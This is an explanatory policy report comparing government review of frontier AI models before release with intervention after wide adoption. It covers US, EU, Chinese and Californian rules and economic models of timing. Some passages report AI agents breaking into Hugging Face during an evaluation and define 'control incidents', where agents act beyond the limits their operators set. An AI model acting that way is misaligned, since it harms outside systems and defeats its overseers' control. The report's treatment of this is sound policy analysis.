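# Government safety review of frontier AI before release and after wide adoption

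## When a government can intervene, and under what rules

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments worry about these models mainly because their skills can be used for harm as well as good. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them, and skills in chemistry and biology can be misused in much the same way.

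Officials who want to act on that worry can examine a model before its developer releases it, or they can allow the release, watch what happens, and change the rules once people and firms depend on the model. Supporters of acting early argue that it could prevent harm that nobody can undo, while supporters of waiting argue that nobody knows much about a model before people use it. The two sides dispute whether the timing of an intervention changes its legitimacy, and whether it changes its effect.

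### Four moments in the life of a model

To describe when a government can intervene, it helps to distinguish four points in a model's life: internal use, release, the first days after release, and wide adoption. Dividing it only into "before" and "after" is too coarse.

A model can cause harm outside the developer even during internal use, when only the developer's own staff and computers work with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during an evaluation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 cites the breach as evidence of a gap in American policy, which has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release.

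Release is the point at which outsiders get access to a model. Developers often prefer a *staged release*, in which a limited group gets the model first and the public gets it later, so "release" can mean either of two dates some weeks apart. This ambiguity causes much of the confusion about American policy. Many people try the model in the first days after its public release, and some look for a *jailbreak*, a way of getting it to do what its *safeguards* should block. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Hardly anyone has built a business on the model at this stage, but many have by the time it is widely adopted. It has then become an *embedded system*, meaning that users have worked it into what they do and would lose time, money or safety if it were removed or changed.

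*Pre-release review* means an assessment of a model, by or for a government, before the developer offers it to the public. *Post-release intervention* means a government order or rule change that restricts, alters or withdraws a model already released. An order can come three days or three years after release, but only the later order affects much of a *reliance interest*, the stake people acquire by arranging their affairs around an existing rule or service. Legislators who want to protect these people can use *grandfathering*, which exempts what is already on the market from a new rule, temporarily or permanently.

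### Legitimacy and effect

An intervention is legitimate to the extent that it has lawful authority, follows a fair and knowable procedure, and is accepted by those it binds. One has to judge each of these separately, because a government that does well on one may still fail on another. A minister may have a sound statute behind an order that takes everybody by surprise. A ban may be popular but have no legal basis. A voluntary test needs hardly any legal authority, since nobody has to submit to it, but the firms may have no way of learning what would count as passing.

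An intervention's effect is the harm it prevents, weighed against the benefit it delays or destroys and the disruption it causes. Disruption is the easiest of these to see, because outages and complaints appear within hours. Delayed benefits are harder to see, because most of the people who would have had them don't know it. Nobody observes the harm that was prevented. If testers find a dangerous capability and the developer fixes it before release, there is no incident to count. A tally of visible results will therefore tend to make inaction look better than it is. It will also tend to make early action look less disruptive than late action, because an early review has few users to disturb.

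### Which models a government can still withdraw

A model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers calculate during training. Who holds the file determines what a government can do after release.

With a *hosted model*, the provider keeps the model file on its own or rented servers, and users send requests and receive answers. The provider can withdraw the model by switching off access. It can also take narrower steps, such as shutting out a country or a class of customers, tightening a filter, or restoring an earlier version. A government that can compel the provider can in effect compel any of these actions.

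An *open-weight model* is one whose file anyone can download, so its release is very nearly the last point at which a government can act on the model itself. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working, and their owners can retrain them to remove the refusals the developer built in. A government could still forbid companies within its reach to use or host the model, and the large ones would probably obey. But that means regulating users one at a time, and it misses the users a security agency worries about most.

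The contrast between hosted and open models is not absolute. Withdrawing a hosted model does not fix the software flaws that an attacker has already found with it, and a thief who copies the weights has, in effect, an open model. Still, anyone who argues that a government can safely wait is nearly always assuming a hosted model, and should say so.

### Whether AI is public infrastructure

Calling a service "public infrastructure" makes withdrawing it sound like depriving people of a necessity. The label should apply only to services that have a very large number of users, lack substitutes, are difficult or expensive to switch away from, and are used in essential services such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

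The number of AI users seems to strengthen the case, but it doesn't show how much they depend on AI. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide, and someone who asked for a recipe counts the same as a clinic that drafts all its letters with the model. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that only about 22 per cent of firms used AI in 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months before. The survey also counts any use of AI, however small.

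The label is weakest on the question of substitutes. Several companies offer broadly similar assistants, and someone who loses one can switch to another within hours. Switching is harder for a firm that has tested its software against one model's behavior, written its procedures around that model and signed contracts on that basis, but its costs are those of changing a supplier, not of losing electricity or water. However, rivals are substitutes only while they stay available, and a rule that halted every frontier model at once would remove them too. If a rule halted only some models, it is far from obvious that the remaining providers could take on hundreds of millions of extra users at short notice.

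The American government is itself pushing AI into essential services. In the order of June 2026 described below, President Trump told the cybersecurity agency CISA to make it easier for critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get AI-based security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". If that succeeds, some uses of some models will count as infrastructure within a few years. For now, "embedded system" fits most cases better, and "public infrastructure" is best kept for the extreme case.

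### The United States: the order of June 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to show a model to the government before releasing it. Instead, there is an executive order, a set of agreements, and a one-page pledge.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order deals mostly with defending government networks, but Section 3 covers AI models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with several other offices, 60 days to do two things.

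One was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order's test covers only skill at attacking and defending computers, and leaves out biological weapons, deception and the other dangers people fear from AI.

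The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

Government access under the order runs for up to 30 days before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not before public release. The summary that heads CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* instead has companies sharing their models before releasing them to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the window correctly in its summary of the order but a few paragraphs later refers to probing models "before public release".

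Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a few banks and utilities on September 1 and to the public on October 1. Under the order, government testers may have the model from August 2, 30 days before those partners get it. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, testers would get the model on September 1, and the partners would start using it before any official had examined it. The order therefore allows earlier testing than most summaries suggest. It also assumes a staged release and has no separate rule for a developer that releases directly to the public.

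The window is also weaker than it sounds, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so two days would satisfy it. Nor does the order specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. They may tell the developer, which may then do as it likes. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Politico obtained and published a draft on May 22 with a 90-day window, which Trump had been due to sign in late May. He postponed the signing after objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, and the version he signed had a 30-day window.

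The government may still be able to stop a model, because the disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws already give the agencies, including export control. The Commerce Department can use an *"is informed" letter* to impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. How far export law reaches a service that runs on American servers is a question for lawyers, but the administration showed it was ready to act outside the voluntary scheme when, within days of the order, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

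### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials took invited companies through the final version. Three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House would not publish it. The order does not require publication, though it classifies only the benchmarking process. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

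Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in industry objected that firms excluded from the discussions might not take part in a review they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine about it, including which models it covers.

Outsiders' knowledge of the document comes from people who saw it but, Axios found, could not scan or photograph it, so their recollections deserve some caution. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, several of them said a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear account of what "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" means. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment,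 limit employees' access to it and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the public version.

The reported definition, if accurate, departs from the order, which covers only cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open-weight models. The exception is odd because early review is the only review that can still change anything for open-weight models. By these accounts, the framework leaves them out and disclaims any restriction on them after release. There may be sensible practical reasons for this, since an American review cannot bind a Chinese developer and most users of a downloaded file never deal with its maker, but these reasons do not make released files any easier to recall. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the *Daily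 Signal*, that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

In July, before anyone had seen the framework, the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the criteria too narrowly, or if the review period is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new funding.

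### Testing agreements and the Accord

The government had already been testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to make these agreements, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, bringing the number of laboratories to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

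The agreements have broader terms than the executive order. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, they provide for testing before and after release, and in classified settings where needed. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI reports its findings, but the agreements give it no power to act on them, so the developer decides what to do.

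By November, CAISI had a new name, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report keeps the old abbreviation. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its British government counterpart, which also tests frontier models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

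CAISI also helped write the one official document that deals directly with internal use. On October 16, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a developer trains or evaluates a model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central concept, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The computer system causes such an incident, whereas it is the target in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies recommend that developers assess the risks before starting a training run, build ways to cut an agent off quickly, and assume that agents will find any gap that exists.

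The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page, is also voluntary. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told the executive branch to use for AI.) Meta and Nvidia are not among the five laboratories that partner with CAISI, and Microsoft, which has a CAISI testing agreement, did not sign the accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes controls meant to monitor models in both training and deployment, so the pledge covers them from internal use to wide adoption. An internal team checks these controls, followed by an external auditor and the board of directors. Trump called the standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), which means that no court will enforce them.

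The Accord was given deadlines on December 3, when officials met the six companies again. The broadcaster CNA reported that the companies agreed to do three things by December 31, 2026: form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance. The government convenes the meetings but does not examine the models.

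Congress may change these rules. Bills that would require testing before release already exist, and the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that it is still unclear what form Congress's effort will take, and that the states may move faster.

### The European Union

European law comes closer than American law to covering a model from before release through wide adoption, and it has penalties. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to a model once its provider first makes it available in the EU, which the Act calls placing it on the market. By then the provider must have drawn up technical documentation, prepared information for firms that build on the model, adopted a copyright policy and published a summary of the training data.

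The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this class. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice on safety send the Commission a report on the model by the time they place it on the market.

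This is only a limited form of pre-release review. The provider does the assessment and sends documents to the Commission, but it does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before launching.

The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider bring the model into compliance, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. This power is strong against a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model would do little more than remove it from the download page.

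Article 111 of the Act also gives providers of existing models more time to comply and exempts some existing systems. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet their duties, two years longer than those who launched afterwards. The extension has a limited effect because companies replace their leading models several times a year, and many of the older models will be gone by the deadline. The exemption for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, is more generous. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply (a date that EU legislators postponed in 2026) generally come under those rules only if their design is later changed significantly. A firm can therefore keep an old system outside the rules by leaving it unchanged, which benefits those who rely on it but gives the supplier a reason not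 to improve it.

### China and California

Unlike the United States and the European Union, China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before releasing certain generative AI services. The requirement comes from interim measures in force since August 2023 and covers services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company submits its paperwork and test results to the provincial office and launches once the filing has gone through. The tests mainly concern content. The company samples its training data for illegal material and uses a bank of questions to check whether the model refuses the ones it should. The measures do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, without offering them to the public in mainland China. After release,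 the provider must stop unlawful output, correct the model and report the matter, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The Chinese government can therefore hold back a release, but its process mostly addresses different risks from those the NSA tests for.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model by the day it deploys it. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send that office regular summaries of its assessments of the risk from *internal*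 use, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws anywhere that bind developers at the internal-use stage. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no California official can use the law to hold back a model or take one off the market.

### Who may act, when, and with what force

| Who may act | When | What they may do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and other US agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Decide whether a model is a covered frontier model; test it | Voluntary for the developer; no power to block release |
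| CAISI (US) | Before and after release | Test models, often with safeguards reduced | Voluntary agreements with five laboratories |
| Signatories of the White House Accord, with their auditors and boards | Training and deployment; first deadlines December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Run and audit internal controls | Voluntary; no legal penalty |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | Any point at which export law applies | Impose a licence requirement by an "is informed" letter | Binding at once on the company that receives it |
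| European Commission | Notification and documents by market placement; intervention afterwards | Demand information, evaluate, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Binding through fines; models from before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before a service opens to the public, and afterwards | Require assessment and filing; order suspension | Binding |
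| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Internal use, release, and after incidents | Receive reports; seek penalties for failures to disclose | Binding duty to disclose; no power to stop a model |

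## Formal models of acting early or late

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time society knows enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

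Economists have since built formal models of parts of this dilemma, using equations to describe a simplified decision. The equations show which factors would favour acting early or late and how large those factors would have to be, but not what a particular AI model will do.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Other products, firms and habits adjust to a technology until changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it makes an embedded system harder to control.

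The dilemma describes the order in which events usually happen, but there can be exceptions. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a young technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Testers who can find a harm in advance provide some of that knowledge early, and some control lasts longer if a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

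Collingridge's main recommendation, ahead of better forecasting, was that societies prefer technologies that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can repair it cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he recommended keeping several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, while accepting that this sacrifices economies of scale. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other cases.

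Frontier AI does well on some items on that list and poorly on others. A hosted model is easy to roll back, but it runs in enormous data centres that only a few companies own. Much of the burden of control also falls on users. Losing a model would cause modest disruption at a hospital that keeps a second supplier and staff who remember the old procedure, but far more at one that has dismissed those staff.

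Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedy. They also report that some readers thought he separated technology from society too sharply, and that one critic found the division into early and late too simple, because people work out what a technology is for while it is still developing. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain influence. The criticism of the early-late division applies with some force to AI, because models succeed one another so quickly that officials may still be able to apply what they learn too late about one model to the next.

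### Waiting before an irreversible act

Economists already had a formula that Collingridge did not have for the value of a chance to learn. It came from a dispute over wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision-maker who can develop a piece of land now or later, does not yet know what preserving it would be worth, and can never undo the development.

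In an invented example, building a dam today yields 2 in the first period and, with equal chances, either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8 in the second. The expected value is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, so a simple calculation favors building. But if the decision-maker can wait one period and learn which outcome is coming, she gives up the first 2, builds only if the outcome is a gain, and expects 5. Without that information, waiting would be worth only 1. The difference of 4 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

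The case for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning, but not risk aversion, since the decision-maker in the example is neutral about risk. Publishing an open-weight model is almost completely irreversible, while releasing a hosted one is only partly so. A review can most easily fail the learning condition. If officials hold a model for 30 days and run no useful test, the delay has no option value.

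Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If building the dam were the only way to find out about it, nobody would learn anything by waiting, and the 4 would disappear.

Irreversibility can also count against early regulation. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may themselves be irreversible. If a rule drives a small developer out of business, or makes a company build an expensive testing operation for a danger that turns out to be imaginary, the damage is hard to undo. Irreversibility may therefore give a government reason to wait before regulating, just as it may give a developer reason to wait before releasing a model.

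### Gradual adoption and the source of learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extended this reasoning from a single project to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, and each year without one makes it less likely. If it does come, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

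A planner who cares about everyone's welfare lets a sector switch once

today's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × the loss if the sector gets stuck.

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors cross the threshold for adoption. The best path of adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating.

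One surprising result is that, if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after an initial period. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent, its expected arrival, if it is coming, at 20 years, and the chance of getting stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it adds 1.8 points, almost 60. Putting the same settings into their formula shows that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case and the first 9 in the faster one.

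Acemoglu and Lensman's formal model concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, whereas a review concerns the release of one product. Thirty days is trivial on that scale, so the model does not support a 30-day review. It is more useful for deciding which uses should come first. Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early, sometimes starting in the sectors where the damage would be greatest. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low, while leaving the others free to choose. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

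But these models assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use and are more likely to be discovered when use is wider.

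Whether adoption can be reversed can change the planner's best choice. Take Gans's two-period model with some invented numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 35 per cent, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Adopting now has an expected first-period value of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If adoption is reversible, the planner can stop if AI proves harmful and continue if it proves safe. The 65 per cent chance of a second-period benefit worth 0.9 adds 0.585, for a total of 0.185, so adopting is worthwhile because of what the planner learns. If adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot stop the damage, and with these numbers the best choice is not to adopt at all. Gans finds that limited adoption can still be worthwhile when it is irreversible, if the planner is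 only slightly pessimistic.

The disagreement between the two papers rests on a factual question, and for AI the answer probably depends on the type of harm. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model finds flaws in software, but not how a school changes when every pupil has an assistant. The case for pre-release review is strongest where laboratory tests are informative and the harm is permanent. The case for waiting until after release to review is strongest where only use is informative and the provider can still undo the release.

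### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

In the models so far, a single planner makes every choice. In practice, a company decides how careful to be, and a government can influence that decision through a rule beforehand or through *liability*, the duty to pay for harm afterwards. Although liability applies after harm occurs, a company that expects to pay may take care early.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

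Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. It prevents 8 of expected harm, so a firm that will have to pay for any loss in full will take it. If the firm owns only 50, it saves itself just 4 and skips the precaution. It also skips it if victims can trace the harm to the firm only half the time. A regulator can require the precaution, but may not know that it would cost another firm 12, in which case the rule wastes 4. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage.

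For frontier AI, some considerations favour liability and others favour review before release. Developers usually know their models better than officials do, which favours liability, although a security agency may know more about attackers. Liability's incentives for caution seem weaker in the worst cases, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the wealth of even a very large company, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model helped the attacker. Liability is cheaper to run, because courts spend money only when somebody sues, while a review costs money for every model, including the harmless ones.

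Shavell's regulator sets a rule once. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, studied one that keeps learning. A product is either good or bad for society, and evidence about it accumulates through costly tests before release and through experience afterwards. Everyone shares the same running estimate of the probability that the product is good. An ideal planner uses three thresholds:

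- If the estimate falls to a rejection threshold before release, the planner gives up on the product.
- If it rises to an adoption threshold, the planner releases it.
- If it falls to a withdrawal threshold after release, the planner takes the product off the market.

The withdrawal threshold is never above the adoption threshold. Before release, the planner can gather more evidence without exposing anyone to harm, so it makes sense to require more certainty. After release, keeping the product on the market generates information, while withdrawal is final. A regulator can therefore consistently let a product stay on the market at a level of confidence that would have been too low to admit it. The basic version of the model assumes that withdrawal has no switching cost. Adding one should widen the gap between the thresholds, since the planner would want more assurance before release and more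 bad news before withdrawal.

In the formal model, an unregulated firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so unlike the planner, it releases at once and never withdraws. Full liability would correct this perfectly if the firm captured all the social benefit of a good product. When much of the benefit goes to others, full liability discourages the firm from developing and testing the product at all. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend liability, alongside approval and withdrawal, for products whose wider benefits are small. Where those benefits are large, they would drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal standards more lenient. They cite the example of Covid-19 vaccines, for which governments sped up approval and protected the makers from lawsuits.

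A developer might claim the same treatment for AI, because its users often gain far more than they pay. But that claim depends on the formal model's assumptions that the firm's test results are public and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. In practice, American developers share results with the government by agreement, and withdrawal ends only some harms, and only for some AI models.

A regulator's power to withdraw a product can also change a firm's behaviour before release. If testing costs little, a firm that fears withdrawal waits longer before releasing than one facing liability set to produce the same withdrawals, because good early evidence keeps its product on the market longer. But revisiting every decision has drawbacks. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine when a regulator should promise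 not to revisit its decision, given that information arrives only once an activity is under way and undoing the activity is costly.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) assumes that the government cannot investigate a product until it is on sale. Before then, a firm divides its resources between making the product work and investigating its harms, so resources spent on harms lower the chance of success. The paper has AI among its intended applications, and mentions the OpenAI safety team that was promised a fifth of the company's computing resources, did not get it, and was later disbanded.

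Their result is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on good regulation after release. The fines, bans and investigations that lead the regulator to decide efficiently at that stage also remove the firm's reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product without knowing its actual harm, and a firm that reveals the harm gains nothing and is fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product, again without knowing its actual harm. A firm could escape the ban by proving how large the harm is, but the fine would then take all its profit. To get firms to investigate before release, the government has to accept worse decisions afterwards, such as smaller fines for serious harms or bans without proof for minor ones.

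Competition makes each firm investigate less, although several firms together may investigate more than a monopolist would. The effect depends partly on how much luck decides who wins the race, because a firm gives up less by spending on safety when the winner is hard to predict.

The formal model applies only partly to AI. It assumes that the government cannot test products before release, but CAISI and UK AISI test some AI models before release. It also deals mainly with products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model or add a filter. Still, it gives a reason for early review that does not depend on the government being a better tester than the company, which is that a company may have little reason to find out about risks early if officials only ever review its product late.

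### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how these considerations trade off. A new hosted model is harmful with probability 0.1. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 a month for 12 months. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of 100 a month until someone detects the problem, which takes two months of use, and the provider then withdraws it. Withdrawal imposes a switching cost, W, on the people who rely on the model.

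Immediate release gives a 90 per cent chance of 120, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 plus W:

108 − 0.1(200 + W)

Now suppose that the government reviews the model for a month first. The review catches 60 per cent of harmful models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. A safe model that passes has 11 months left, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.95 × 110 = 94.05. Four in ten harmful models get through, and the value is

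94.05 − 0.04(200 + W)

The review loses 13.95 in benefit, 9 from the delay and 4.95 from wrongly blocking safe models. It also cuts the chance of the harmful outcome by 6 percentage points. The loss and the gain are equal when 0.06(200 + W) = 13.95, which gives W = 32.5. The review is better than immediate release only when W is above 32.5.

| Switching cost W | Immediate release | Review that catches 60% | Review that catches 30% |
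|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 85.65 | 79.35 |
| 40 | 84 | 84.45 | 77.25 |
| 200 | 68 | 78.05 | 66.05 |

At W = 40 the options are nearly tied, and which is better depends on the quality of the test. If the review catches 30 per cent of harmful models, it comes out worse by 6.75, and W would have to exceed 265 for it to come out better.

Faster detection improves late action too. Cutting the detection time from two months to half a month raises the break-even W from 32.5 to 182.5. A government that wants to wait should therefore invest in monitoring and, as Collingridge proposed, in keeping W low. W tends to grow as users build the model into their work.

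The form of the review matters as much. If officials test the model while the developer is still finishing it, so no month is lost, the review is the better choice even at W = 0. The same is true if a mistaken "block" only delays a safe model by another month. The early, voluntary testing in the American order of June 2026 comes closer to these gentler versions, but a finding that the developer ignores does not count as a catch here.

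### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that harm stops when the model is withdrawn. If the model is instead open-weight, a harmful one causes 100 of harm a month for the rest of the year. Immediate release is then worth 108 − 120 = −12, while the review that catches 60 per cent is worth 50.05 and the one that catches 30 per cent is worth 17.05. The weaker review, which did not justify a month's delay for a hosted model, clearly does so for an open-weight one. The same applies to a hosted model whose harm continues after withdrawal.

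The example also leaves out rival developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that open-weight models lag the best models by about four months. If the danger is a capability that outsiders could misuse, blocking one model delays the danger by roughly that long, until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Misuse after that date would happen under either policy, so it can't be counted as harm the review prevents. If a harmful hosted model would have gone undetected for eight months, blocking it prevents about four months of misuse instead of eight.

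Four months may still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software, but may otherwise be worth little. The figure is an average across general abilities, so the lag in a specialised skill could be shorter or longer. If rivals learn by studying the leading model's answers, holding that model back may slow them too. This argument does not apply to harms from one company's own product, such as bad medical advice from a widely used assistant, because a rival's downloadable model does not automatically reproduce them.

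The example includes learning from use only as a way to catch bad models. Users also discover benefits that nobody planned for, and what they discover about one model helps developers and officials with the next. Leaving this out biases the example towards review. But the example also leaves out a benefit of review, since a developer may repair a fault that the review finds and so turn a harmful model into a useful one.

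Staged release is a middle course. A tenth of the users get the model for two months, with a tenth of the benefit, the harm and the switching cost, and then it is opened to everyone. If use by this small group reveals every harmful model in that time, the value is 91.8 − 0.1(20 + 0.1W). At W = 40 that is 89.4, better than both immediate release and the review. But if it reveals only half of the harmful models, and the rest do two months of damage after the full release, the value at W = 40 is only 77.6, worse than either.

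Whether staging works therefore depends on who is in the first group. Banks and utilities may be good at finding out whether a model is useful and reliable, but they are less likely to reveal how criminals would use it, because trusted partners are chosen for being unlikely to misuse it. Expert testers who imitate attackers can fill part of that gap, which is a reason to combine staging with a review.

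### Inputs that nobody has measured

None of these calculations can show that a government should review frontier models, because most of the inputs have not been measured for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained their 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to account for less severe misuse. They warn that the best path depends on a few highly uncertain parameters. Tests provide some evidence on detection, but calculating the true catch rate also requires knowing how many harmful models passed. Outages and withdrawals provide some evidence of switching costs, mostly short-term ones.

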